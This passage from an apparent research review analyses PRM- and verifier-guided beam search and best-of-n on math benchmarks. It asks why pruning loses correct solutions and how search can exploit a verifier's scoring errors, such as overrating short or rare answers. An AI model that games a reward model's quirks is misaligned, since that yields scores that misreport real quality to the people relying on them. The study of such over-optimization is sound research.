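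In longer strings, the number of prefixes that start with 1 doubles with each symbol in the first half, and all of them outscore every prefix that starts with 0. They therefore fill any beam that keeps up to 2^(H/2 − 1) prefixes. With H = 20, even a beam of 512 is too small, and the search gets a reward of about 0.002 when a reward of 1 was available.

In a second example, Rohatgi and colleagues raise the consolation reward to 0.5 at every length and use a verifier that gives extra weight to high rewards. For H = 4, the better opening then scores 1.75 and the other scores 2, so the search still discards the better one. The required beam width still grows exponentially with H.

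Both examples depend on graded rewards. If every answer is either right or wrong, a prefix's average reward is its chance of success. A viable prefix then always outscores a non-viable one, so an exact verifier can't cause a pruning failure. The chance of success after a prefix is also the average of the chances after each possible next step, so at least one next step is no worse than the prefix. A search that could list every next step would therefore reach the right answer while keeping only one prefix at each step. Cinquin and colleagues make the same point about greedy search, and add that a language model can't list every step. A real search samples a few steps and may miss the good ones. If a good next step appears 20% of the time, four samples all miss it 41% of the time. In those cases the search fails because it never generated a viable prefix, not because it pruned one.

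Pruning therefore fails on GSM8K and MATH only when the verifiers' scores are wrong. With graded rewards, changing what the verifier estimates would help. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search succeeds no matter how many prefixes it keeps if each prefix's score is the best reward still reachable from it. For right-or-wrong answers, the "hard" Monte Carlo label, which is 1 if any completion succeeds, approximates that best reward.

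Beam search can also discard correct solutions when no reward model guides the pruning. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse a beam search that ranks unfinished responses by the policy model's own estimated probabilities and uses a reward model only on finished ones. They construct a case in which a search that keeps only one prefix at each step discards the best response at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. In another case, the correct next token has a probability of 2%. With up to 156 samples per prefix and at most half that many survivors, the search loses the correct response at least half the time, because rare wrong tokens that happen to be sampled displace it.

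### Telling pruning loss from exploitation

Exploitation is only one cause of pruning failures, so counting the failures doesn't show whether exploitation occurred. Joo and Klabjan call any case where non-viable prefixes outscore the viable ones over-optimization, but the errors in their model include random noise as well as bias.

Early pruning can reduce coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, because the search concentrates on too few openings or because it exploits the verifier's errors. An experiment can separate these causes by also recording the share of finished solutions that are correct. Suppose that independent samples are correct 30% of the time on a group of problems and cover nearly all of them, while two searches each cover only 70%. In the first search, half of the finished solutions are correct, so the verifier improves the average solution and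 coverage falls because the search concentrates on too few openings. In the second, only 20% are correct, so the verifier selects solutions worse than chance. If that share keeps falling as the budget grows while the verifier's scores rise, the search is exploiting the verifier.

The average can hide problems on which the verifier is badly wrong, so the pruning steps that removed the last viable prefix should be checked individually. The check compares each prefix's score with the fraction of its completions that succeed. If the discarded prefixes scored 0.2 but half of their completions succeed, the verifier underrated them. It overrated the surviving prefixes if they scored 0.9 and never succeed, and a search with a larger budget will find more prefixes like these. This comparison suits verifiers that predict the probability of success, because their scores are on the same scale as the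 completion rates.

Running the search again with random scores, at the same N and M, would show how much coverage it loses through shared openings alone. Joo and Klabjan ran a similar test by adding random noise to the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy model and 100 MATH-500 problems. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 did not reduce the accuracy of ordinary beam search. A standard deviation of 1 reduced it by 12.7% relative to accuracy without noise, and a standard deviation of 3 by 16.9%. Noise that large almost completely obscures scores between 0 and 1, so the PRM's ranking still helped more than it hurt in that search. With only 100 problems, smaller differences would be hard to detect.

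In their failure analysis, Yu and colleagues already collected most of the data these tests need, since they had an OVM score and a set of completions for every candidate. But they report only whether a viable prefix survived each cut, so their results don't show whether the OVMs underrated the prefixes the search discarded or overrated the ones it kept.

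## Why easy problems suffer in one study and hard problems in another

Studies that break results down by difficulty differ on where search does harm. Snell and colleagues found that beam search got worse on the easiest problems and helped on harder ones, while Yu and colleagues found that the harm grew with difficulty. A single search can produce both results, because the first concerns accuracy and the second concerns coverage.

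### The two sets of results

Snell and colleagues sorted their 500 test problems into five equal groups by how often the policy model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. They compared beam search (M = 4) with weighted best-of-n at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently more accurate than best-of-n. On the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

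Each group contains only 100 problems, so chance affects these comparisons more than the overall ones. A fall in both easy groups is harder to attribute to chance than a fall in one, but Snell and colleagues show the results only in a bar chart and don't give the size of either fall.

Yu and colleagues used the MATH dataset's human-assigned difficulty levels. They compared a search's coverage with that of the same number of independent solutions, using DeepSeekMath 7B as the policy model. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

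| Verifier and finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, 1 solution | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |
| OVM, 1 solution | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| OVM, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

When a method finishes only one solution, coverage equals accuracy, so the one-solution rows are also accuracy results. In those rows, search beats a single sample at every level, including the easiest. At 32 solutions, search does worse than sampling at every level. With the OVM, the gap grows steadily with difficulty, while with the PRM it is largest at Level 4 and slightly smaller at Level 5.

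Yu and colleagues also tested on a level they had left out of training. For Level 4, the deficit at 32 solutions grew from 43.8 to 46.1 points with the PRM and from 19.3 to 25.8 with the OVM. For Level 5, it grew from 37.8 to 39.1 with the PRM and from 23.9 to 32.8 with the OVM. They conclude that unfamiliar problems make the deficit worse. The OVM results support this fairly well, but the PRM's deficit grew by only one or two points. The policy model wasn't trained on the missing level either, so the change can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

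### How much each measure can fall

Coverage can fall only a little on easy problems, however badly a search goes wrong. Suppose a search's 32 finished solutions are near-copies of one another, so all are right or all are wrong, and the verifier doesn't help choose which solution to copy. The search then has the same coverage as a single solution.

| Chance that one solution is correct | 90% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
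|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 32 independent solutions | 100% | 100% | 97% | 48% | 15% |
| Coverage of 32 copies | 90% | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Loss in points | 10 | 50 | 87 | 46 | 14 |

The copying is equally severe in every column, yet the loss ranges from 10 to 87 points. It is largest on problems that the policy model solves about one time in ten, and smaller on problems so hard that even 32 independent attempts usually fail. The PRM's deficit in Yu and colleagues' results follows a similar pattern, peaking at Level 4. Pruning also fails more often when viable prefixes are scarce, so the verifier may really do worse on harder problems. But Yu and colleagues report only the differences in coverage at each level, so we can't tell how much of the possible loss occurred.

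On hard problems, where the policy model seldom reaches the right answer, a vote over independent solutions usually picks a wrong one, even when the pool contains a right one. Replacing independent sampling with a search can then reduce coverage a lot, but accuracy is already so low that any large change must be an improvement. On easy problems the vote is nearly always right, so a search can lower accuracy but hardly raise it.

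The choice of baseline doesn't explain the opposite trends. If Yu and colleagues had matched the methods on sampling, the baseline would have had up to 256 independent solutions instead of 32. This would raise the baseline's coverage from 48% to 99% on a problem with a 2% success rate, but barely change it on one with a 90% success rate. Equal sampling would make the loss on hard problems look even larger relative to the loss on easy ones.

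### One search that produces both patterns

Suppose that every solution with a sound first step reaches the right answer, and all the others reach the same wrong answer. The policy model writes a sound first step 70% of the time on easy problems and 10% of the time on hard ones. Suppose also that all finished solutions get the same score, so the weighted vote is an ordinary majority vote.

One method samples 32 independent solutions, while the other runs a beam search whose 32 finished solutions all descend from one opening. On both easy and hard problems, the verifier multiplies by five the odds that the surviving opening is sound. The odds rise from 7:3 to 35:3 (a 92% probability) on easy problems, and from 1:9 to 5:9 (36%) on hard ones.

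| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, independent sampling | 99% | 0% |
| Accuracy, beam search | 92% | 36% |
| Coverage, independent sampling | 100% | 97% |
| Coverage, beam search | 92% | 36% |

The search's accuracy falls 7 points on easy problems and rises 36 on hard ones, as in the results of Snell and colleagues. Its coverage falls 8 points on easy problems and 61 on hard ones, as in the results of Yu and colleagues. The verifier has no special weakness on either kind of problem, and it improves the chosen opening on both. So a loss confined to easy problems doesn't by itself show exploitation, and a loss of coverage that grows with difficulty doesn't by itself show that the verifier gets worse.

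The example doesn't reproduce Snell and colleagues' finding that beam search's own accuracy on easy problems fell as its budget grew. Shared openings can't explain that drop when M = 4. At a budget of 4, the search keeps one prefix per round, so its four final solutions share everything except their last step. At a larger budget, the solutions can't share more than that and will often share less, so accuracy would stay level or rise if the PRM chose equally good prefixes from the larger pool.

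Accuracy can fall only if the PRM ranks wrong prefixes at the top more often when it has more candidates to score, as we would expect from exploitation. If the fall is real, it is better evidence for exploitation than beam search ending below best-of-n, which shared openings alone could explain.

### Is a mostly correct verifier easier to exploit?

Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM's judgments on easy problems are already mostly right, so further search mainly amplifies whatever spurious features the PRM has learned to reward. They suggest that search can help on harder problems because the policy model seldom finds the right answer by itself and search can guide it there.

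Search does more harm on easy problems, even though the verifier is more often right on them, perhaps because good and bad candidates differ less there. Suppose the PRM's score for a prefix is its true chance of success plus an unrelated error, such as a bonus for certain phrases, and that this error has a standard deviation of 0.05. On an easy problem, nearly every prefix is likely to succeed, so the true chances might have a standard deviation of only 0.03. On a problem of middling difficulty, some prefixes are bound to fail and others are nearly certain to succeed, so the standard deviation of the true chances might be 0.2.

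By Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for independent normal noise, real quality would account for 26% of any gain in score on the easy problem and 94% on the medium one. Selecting for high scores on the easy problem therefore mostly selects for the quirk, which supports the first part of the explanation.

But noise of this kind only slows the improvement and can't lower accuracy. The explanation therefore works only if the features the PRM overrates are more common in wrong prefixes than in right ones. Shortness might be such a feature, since a solution that stops after two steps has often left something out. Snell and colleagues do not test whether this condition holds. They could test it by having the policy model complete the highest-scoring prefixes and some randomly chosen ones on the same easy problems. The condition would hold if the highest-scoring prefixes succeeded less often.

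The second part of the explanation is better supported, but it doesn't rule out exploitation on hard problems. Wrong candidates are more common there, and Park and colleagues found that PRMs overestimate the chance of success most on hard and unfamiliar problems. If a search raised accuracy from near zero to 36%, but would have reached 50% without the steps that the PRM overrated, we would see only the gain.

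### Easy problems can suffer without any pruning

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models on problems of different difficulty, with different numbers of samples and search settings. Only one was a PRM, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. The other, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was an outcome reward model. The paper compared plain best-of-n with a majority vote.

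They grouped problems by difficulty, based on how many of ten attempts the policy model got right. Level 1 problems had nine or ten correct attempts, and Level 5 problems had at most one. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy model and 128 solutions per problem.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 163 | 83 | 56 | 65 | 133 | 500 |
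| Majority vote | 98.8% | 98.8% | 80.4% | 49.2% | 5.3% | 65.4% |
| Best-of-128, outcome reward model | 99.4% | 92.8% | 69.6% | 58.5% | 17.3% | 67.8% |
| Best-of-128, PRM | 88.3% | 71.1% | 78.6% | 53.8% | 21.8% | 62.2% |

Choosing answers by PRM score instead of by the vote lost 40 right answers on the first two difficulty levels and gained 22 on the fifth. Pruning can't have caused the loss, because the program didn't search step by step. It had the right solutions to those problems but returned wrong ones.

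Part of this trend follows from the way the groups were made. On problems that the policy model nearly always solves, a majority vote leaves almost no room for improvement, and on problems that it almost never solves, the vote is nearly always wrong. Even choosing a solution at random would do worse than the vote at Level 1. But a random solution there should be right at least 90% of the time, or slightly less because ten attempts give only a rough estimate. The PRM's choice from 128 solutions was right 88.3% of the time, so picking the highest score was apparently no better than picking at random, and perhaps worse. This suggests that the PRM gave some wrong solutions its highest scores.

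Snell and colleagues saw no such decline on easy problems when they used weighted best-of-n with a PRM matched to their policy model.

The harm was much smaller on other datasets. On 500 GSM8K problems, choosing by PRM score lost 1.4 points at Level 1 but gained at every other level, raising overall accuracy from 83.2% to 87.8%. On 200 OlympiadBench problems, it did at least as well as the vote at every level. For the PRM, the evidence of harm to easy problems is strong only on MATH, although Li and colleagues describe the harm as prevalent across datasets. In their five runs on MATH, overall accuracy with the PRM and best-of-n ranged from 61% to 70%, so small differences between the methods mean little.

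Li and colleagues then sorted the MATH problems by the dataset's own levels, as Yu and colleagues had done. Choosing by PRM score still did worse than the vote at Level 1 (79% against 93%) and better at Level 5 (46% against 37%), so changing the definition of difficulty didn't reverse the trend. This is evidence that the two beam search studies disagree mainly because of the difference between accuracy and coverage, although the result comes from best-of-n, not beam search, and uses a different baseline.

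They also tested Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly returns to promising branches and extends them. With 32 rollouts on each of 200 problems, returning the path with the highest reward was less accurate than a majority vote over independent solutions on the two easiest levels. Taking a majority vote over the tree's own solutions instead lowered accuracy on hard problems but raised it on easy ones, so at least some of the loss on easy problems came from how the final answer was chosen.

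### Rare wrong answers

As the number of samples grew, coverage kept rising, but accuracy levelled off at about 30 samples. Li and colleagues found that a larger sample changed the returned answer from right to wrong more often with the reward models than with the vote. Since accuracy stayed about level, changes from wrong to right must have been roughly as common.

For most problems, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples. Li and colleagues infer that reward models misjudge unusual answers because the models' training data contain few of them. This may be true, but the count doesn't establish it. A large sample can contain dozens of different wrong answers that each appear once or twice, so the highest-scoring one would often be rare even if the scores were random.

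A rare answer is almost certainly wrong on an easy problem, because the right answer is common. On a hard problem the right answer is itself rare, so a method that sometimes prefers rare answers can find it where a majority vote can't. This would produce losses on easy problems and gains on hard ones even if the reward model were equally unreliable on both.

The tests of search settings fit this account. Best-of-n became less accurate as Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes the policy model's output more varied. The majority vote and coverage stayed steady until the temperature passed 0.9. The samples still included right answers, but the wrong answers were more varied, which gave the reward models more rare ones to overrate. Tree search was most accurate with five branches per node and a depth of three or five steps, and less accurate with wider trees.

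Li and colleagues conclude that a search should limit diversity. This is compatible with the finding that beam search loses coverage because its solutions are too similar, because accuracy and coverage are different measures. A more varied pool is more likely to contain a right answer, which raises coverage. It is also more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score, which lowers accuracy if the program returns only the highest-scoring solution.

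### Difficulty depends on the policy model

Snell and colleagues found that grouping problems by the policy model's own success rate predicted the benefit of extra sampling better than MATH's hand-assigned levels did. But these groups differ between models. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model than those in the tests above, solves 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time. If we sorted the problems into five equal groups by this model's success rate, it would usually solve those in the first three groups and most of those in the fourth, so most "level 4" problems would be hard only compared with those in the easier groups.

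Liu and colleagues therefore set fixed thresholds for difficulty. They called a problem easy if the policy model solved it at least half the time, medium if it solved it 10% to 50% of the time, and hard below that. With policy models of fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-n did better on easy problems and beam search did better on harder ones, as Snell and colleagues had found. With the 72-billion-parameter model, best-of-n did best in all three groups.

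A stronger policy model changes the overall result partly by moving problems between groups. In the worked example above, a problem on which a small model writes a sound opening 10% of the time belongs in the hard column, where search raises accuracy by 36 points. If a larger model writes a sound opening to the same problem 70% of the time, the problem moves to the easy column, where search lowers accuracy by 7 points. The verifier is as informative as before, but it has less to correct. Best-of-n can therefore outperform beam search after the policy model changes, even on a test set where beam search once did well.

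This can't explain why best-of-n also did best on the problems that were still hard for the 72-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models reason well enough not to need step-by-step selection, but that is a weak explanation for problems the model solves less than 10% of the time. Fewer than a quarter of the problems had success rates of 80% or below, so the hard group must have been small, and chance may have had a large effect. The PRMs may also have been worse at judging this model's steps.

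## How the result changes with the verifier, the model and the task

Snell and colleagues measured their budget curves with one policy model (PaLM 2-S*), one PRM and one set of competition problems. They believed that the model was representative of many language models and expected their findings to carry over to similar ones. Later experiments have varied the model, the PRM and the problems, but rarely one at a time.

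### Human labels on another model's solutions

Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of human-labelled solution steps. Even best-of-n sampling could exploit this PRM, though they give no figures. They suspected the cause was a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset and PaLM 2's solutions. Human labels for PaLM 2's solutions would have been expensive, so they switched to Monte Carlo labels.

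After the switch, the PRM learned from its own policy model's solutions, and it learned to predict success instead of judging correctness. Either change could have made it harder to exploit. An experiment could separate their effects by keeping GPT-4's solutions and labeling their steps with PaLM 2's completions, which would change only the labels.

Lightman and colleagues' results favour the mismatch explanation. Their PRM was trained on the same kind of human labels, but it scored solutions from a GPT-4 model like the one that generated its training solutions. It remained reliable in pools of 1,860 solutions.

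There is also some evidence that the labels matter. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues trained several verifiers on solutions by the same policy model they later tested, so there was no mismatch. One PRM was trained on correctness labels from DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that judged each step, and another on Monte Carlo labels from eight completions per step. The table gives best-of-n accuracy on MATH-500.

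| Policy model | Correctness labels, n = 128 | Correctness labels, n = 512 | Monte Carlo labels, n = 128 | Monte Carlo labels, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.6% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3% | 58.4% | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 41.8% | 42.7% | 43.6% |

With correctness labels, accuracy fell for all three policy models as the pool grew, and with Monte Carlo labels it rose for all three. But the changes are small, and the pattern doesn't hold on the other two sets of problems. Accuracy also fell by 0.6 to 1.1 points on the same problems with another PRM, which used a different formula to turn sampled completions into labels. So best-of-n accuracy can fall even when the PRM's training solutions come from the right model, but it isn't clear that correctness labels cause the drop.

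A mismatch can also arise when problems differ from those the PRM was trained on. Cinquin and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM's scores tracked the correctness of the final answer more closely on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied its training problems, than on their other problem sets. A PRM may therefore guide search well on the benchmark its makers used to test it but badly on other problems.

Better training does help. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), search became more accurate and used fewer tokens as the PRM improved. The same work cites a finding that search with an oracle, a verifier that returns the true value of every prefix, is orders of magnitude more efficient than search with a learned PRM. We would expect this gap if the verifier limits the result more than the search procedure does.

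### Which steps a verifier judges well

A verifier can be good on average and still be poor at the steps where a search relies on it most. Chen and colleagues tested this with PRMBench, a benchmark for finding the faulty steps in a solution. They compared a PRM trained on correctness with a *value model*, their term for a verifier that predicts success. The PRM was better at finding errors in early steps, and the value model was better at finding them in later steps.

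This is partly because a value model estimates whether the policy model will reach the right answer, rather than whether the current step is correct. An early wrong step can deserve a high score because the policy model may still recover from it. An error near the end usually spoils the answer, so predicting failure there gives the same result as detecting the error. The benchmark therefore understates how useful a value model is in early steps, at least for search. It is harder to explain why the correctness PRM got worse in later steps.

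In Chen and colleagues' terms, the PRM of Snell and colleagues is a value model. It was probably least reliable in the first rounds, when a beam search discards openings that it can't recover. Cinquin and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM was also less reliable on early steps. They describe its reliability as degrading with "reasoning depth", by which they mean distance from the end of the solution. *PRM-BAS* (2025), which studied problems that combine text and images, also found a high training loss in early steps, where the PRM's scores varied most. The first round of pruning therefore picks the extremes of a wide range of scores when the scores are least dependable.

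A correctness PRM has a different weakness in the early rounds. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a problem that asks for p(0) + p(4), where p(x) is a polynomial of degree 4 with leading coefficient 1 and roots that include 1, 2 and 3. One solution begins by writing p(x) as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r). Then p(0) is 6r and p(4) is 24 − 6r, so the answer is 24 whatever r is. Another solution begins with four unknown coefficients and substitutes x = 1. Both openings are correct, so a perfect judge of correctness would score them equally, even though the first needs only two more lines to reach the answer and the second needs a page of algebra.

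Chen and colleagues therefore built BiRM, a verifier that scores each prefix by adding a weighted forecast to its correctness score. If their account is right, the combination should help search on more kinds of problem than either score alone.

### Gentle and harsh cuts in the same program

Their beam search results allow a fairly direct test. They varied both N and the number of survivors, using Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as policy models. When the number of survivors equals N, the program discards nothing and writes one continuation for each prefix, which amounts to best-of-n. The published tables therefore include results for both best-of-n and beam search, from the same program and at the same budget, for N = 4, 8 and 20.

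The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the program starts to discard prefixes. The verifier is the PRM with correctness labels, and each figure is an average over the three policy models. Gaokao2023, which the verifiers were not trained on, is the hardest of the three problem sets.

| Problems and survivors | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, half survive | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
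| GSM8K, one survives | −1.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| MATH-500, half survive | +1.5 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| MATH-500, one survives | +0.6 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Gaokao2023, half survive | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.6 |
| Gaokao2023, one survives | +1.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Differences below about a point could be noise, since each figure averages only three runs. When pruning keeps half the prefixes, it makes little difference on GSM8K but helps on the two harder sets, even at larger budgets. When it keeps only one, it compares worse with best-of-n as the budget grows. On MATH-500, its small lead becomes a deficit by N = 20, far below the budgets at which Snell and colleagues saw beam search lose its lead.

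When the search keeps only one candidate, raising N from 4 to 20 reduces the fraction kept from one in four to one in twenty. The M = √N form of Snell and colleagues' search also keeps a smaller fraction as the budget rises, while their M = 4 form does not. Chen and colleagues' results make it more plausible that the M = √N form was the one that dropped below best-of-n, although those results come from other models and much smaller budgets.

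On MATH-500, the average accuracy of the one-survivor search still rose from 47.4% at N = 4 to 49.5% at N = 20, so these results don't show exploitation. Best-of-n rose faster, from 46.8% to 51.3%. The final candidates of a one-survivor search differ only in their last step, so choosing among them adds little compared with choosing among twenty independent solutions.

Chen and colleagues also increased N from 20 to 100. When the search kept half the prefixes, the extra sampling barely changed average accuracy, which rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on Gaokao2023 and fell by 0.2 on MATH-500.

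There is no unpruned run at N = 100. The nearest comparison is with the separate best-of-128 results. On GSM8K, the PRM-guided search scored 2.6, 4.3 and 3.8 points lower than best-of-128 for the three policy models. The two were about level on MATH-500, and the search scored 0.6 to 2.5 points higher on Gaokao2023. The budgets differ slightly, but Chen and colleagues tried three settings for the number of survivors and report the search's best result, which favours the search.

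The GSM8K deficit should be read more cautiously than its size suggests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the unpruned run in the search program reached 88.7% at N = 20, while the separate best-of-n program reached 92.7% at 128 solutions and only 92.9% at 512. It would be odd for accuracy to rise four points and then almost stop, so the two programs may differ in something besides pruning, such as how they score finished solutions. Chen and colleagues do say that search sometimes did worse than repeated sampling at the same compute, and they blame the verifier.

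### The same search with three verifiers

Which problems benefit from discarding prefixes depends on the verifier. The table shows the effect, in points, of discarding half the prefixes at N = 20, averaged over the three policy models. Chen and colleagues call the first verifier an outcome reward model, but it is an OVM because they train it by giving every token the final answer's label.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Gaokao2023 |
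|---|---|---|---|
| OVM | +2.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| PRM with correctness labels | −0.3 | +1.2 | +2.6 |
| BiRM, both scores combined | +0.8 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

The OVM helps on the easiest problems and the PRM on the hardest, which fits the polynomial example. Most openings on GSM8K are correct, so the PRM's correctness scores barely separate them, while the OVM can still favour those likely to lead to the right answer. Wrong steps are more common on Gaokao2023, so removing them helps more. However, the size of the OVM's gain on GSM8K is doubtful because more than half of it comes from one policy model.

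BiRM is the only verifier that gained in all three columns, and it also gained with each of the three policy models. But Chen and colleagues set the weight on BiRM's forecast separately for nearly every pairing of model and problem set, at values from 1 to 3.5. The other two verifiers had no such setting, so this tuning may partly explain BiRM's consistency.

At larger budgets, choosing between the two simpler verifiers by their best-of-n results would have meant picking the worse one for beam search. In best-of-128 on GSM8K, the PRM matched or slightly beat the OVM with every policy model, but in beam search with N = 100, the OVM led by 1.6, 2.8 and 2.4 points. Each ranking comes from comparisons within a single program, so differences between the programs can't explain the OVM's lead in beam search.

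### Other repetitions with open models

The table sets the original experiment beside three repetitions. The budget is the largest number of candidates per round.

| Study | Policy model | PRM | Largest budget | Beam search compared with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | Monte Carlo labels, same policy model | 256 | Level or below at the largest budgets |
| Hugging Face | Llama 3.2 1B | Trained on another model's solutions | 256 | Ahead overall, behind on simpler problems |
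| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness labels, same policy model | 100 | Apparently behind on GSM8K, level on MATH-500, ahead on Gaokao2023 |
| Cinquin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 24 | No significant difference |

Like Snell and colleagues, the two replications that break down their results by difficulty find the loss on problems that the policy model already solves most of the time. An overall reversal is much rarer. Liu and colleagues, who varied the PRM and the policy model more widely, found that either method could perform better.

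Cinquin and colleagues used a budget of 24, which is too small to test for a reversal at 256. But beam search, which had a clear lead at small budgets in the original experiment, had no early lead here for a larger budget to erase, even though it sampled three times as many candidates as the best-of-8 baseline.

The policy model may explain this, because a PRM has less to correct when the policy model is already strong. A majority vote over eight solutions reached 71.4%, and best-of-8 with the PRM raised that only to 72.7%. When the same team raised the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 in a search that keeps only the best prefix, accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%. Extra candidates also brought little in the one-prefix searches of Chen and colleagues.

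Cinquin and colleagues tried other kinds of search with the same PRM. Monte Carlo tree search, which in their version used only the scores of finished solutions, reached 71.2%, not significantly different from best-of-8. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the unfinished prefix with the highest score, reached only 46.0%. It compares prefixes of different lengths directly, so it depends more on intermediate scores than beam search does, and it finished fewer solutions. These results suggest that a search performs worse the more it relies on the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions.

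The tree searches also generated far more text than best-of-8 but returned solutions with fewer steps and tokens. Snell and colleagues had seen very short solutions in their search results too, so the preference for short solutions isn't limited to PaLM 2 and its PRM. Cinquin and colleagues don't report whether the shorter solutions were more often wrong.

### Long reasoning traces

The policy models in these repetitions date from 2024 and write fairly short solutions. Newer reasoning models write long traces in which they try an approach, identify a mistake and start again. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that PRM-guided beam search on such traces did not consistently beat methods that use no PRM.

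There are three reasons to expect trouble with long traces. First, even a 1% risk of a pruning failure at each cut gives an 87% chance of at least one failure over two hundred cuts. Second, in a trace of two hundred steps, a search would make most of its cuts more than 30 steps from the end. Cinquin and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM's scores about 30 steps before the end of a solution were only weakly related to the final answer, even on familiar problems. Third, the policy model later corrects some of the mistakes in these traces, so a search may discard a trace because the PRM marked down a step that the model was about to correct.

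Zhang, Gao and colleagues trace the shortfall to what they call *step quality degradation*. As the search proceeds, the expected quality of a step follows a concave curve, either rising to a peak and then declining or declining from the start. Guiding the search for longer therefore makes the later steps worse.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues propose a remedy, Z-Score Guided Early Stopping, which tries to detect the peak and halts the search there. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. The rule computes z-scores for the PRM's rewards locally, so it compares a step with its neighbours rather than with a fixed threshold. If four recent steps scored 0.70, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.76, their average is 0.73 and their standard deviation is about 0.022. A next step at 0.66 would have a z-score of about −3.1, which is a sharp drop, though 0.66 might be a good score on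 a harder problem. They report that the rule beat both ordinary PRM-guided beam search and the methods without a PRM on several mathematics benchmarks and with models of several sizes.

This failure may not be exploitation. An early-stopping rule based on PRM scores can find the peak only if the scores reflect the decline that follows. If the search were exploiting the PRM, it would keep finding high-scoring steps while the reasoning got worse, and the rule would have no signal to stop. So if early stopping works as reported, the scores must reflect at least some of the degradation. This suggests that the search is more likely to have run out of good continuations, or pruned them, than to have found steps the PRM overrates.

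### Questions without a single right answer

There is less evidence outside mathematics. The PRM-guided gains on MR-BEN, which covers ten subjects, came from searches with at most 16 candidates, so we can infer little from them about large budgets.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers open-ended questions in medicine and science. These have no answer key, so a language model judges each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. A response that meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 5 scores 0.5. Best-of-n, judge-guided revision and judge-guided beam search all improved responses, by different amounts.

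If a judge scores partial answers against the whole rubric, beam search will favour those that address many criteria early, whether or not they would lead to the best final answers. This happens because an unfinished answer can only meet the criteria it has reached so far. A PRM that forecasts the final outcome doesn't have this problem.

Tied scores are another problem. With four equally weighted criteria and true-or-false verdicts, only five scores are possible, so at least four of any twenty candidates must share one. A search that keeps only the best few would often have to choose among tied candidates at random. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight settings they compared. When they used the scores to train policy models, ratings gave the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. Yet with the stronger of their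 two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, the ratings agreed less often with a panel of three larger models. Less accurate scores were often more useful for training, apparently because they distinguished between similar responses. These results come from training, but beam search also needs scores that distinguish between similar candidates, since the prefixes it compares often differ by a single step.

Exploitation is also harder to detect on questions without a right answer, because coverage and accuracy can't be measured and the only check on one judge is another judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton faced the same problem when they used a larger reward model in place of human opinion. A study of judge-guided search could similarly plot the scores of the guiding judge and a stronger judge at each budget. But if both judges overrate confident or well-organised prose, both scores would rise while the answers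 got no better.

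## Changes to search and verifier that limit the loss

Researchers have tried to reduce these losses by changing how the search chooses which partial solutions to keep, whether it can recover from a bad choice, how much it samples, and how they train the verifier. Some of these changes make it harder for an overrated step to dominate the search, while others make the search less likely to discard every correct partial solution.

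### Choosing survivors by weighted chance

Ordinary beam search always keeps the highest-scoring prefixes. Yu and colleagues instead tested sampling prefixes at random, weighted by score. Each prefix gets a weight of exp(s/T), where s is its score and T is the temperature setting. Its chance of being drawn is its share of the total weight, a calculation known as a softmax. The table shows the chance that a single draw picks each of four prefixes.

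| Score | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72.1% | 32.6% | 25.8% |
| 0.8 | 26.5% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 21.8% | 24.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 16.2% | 24.0% |

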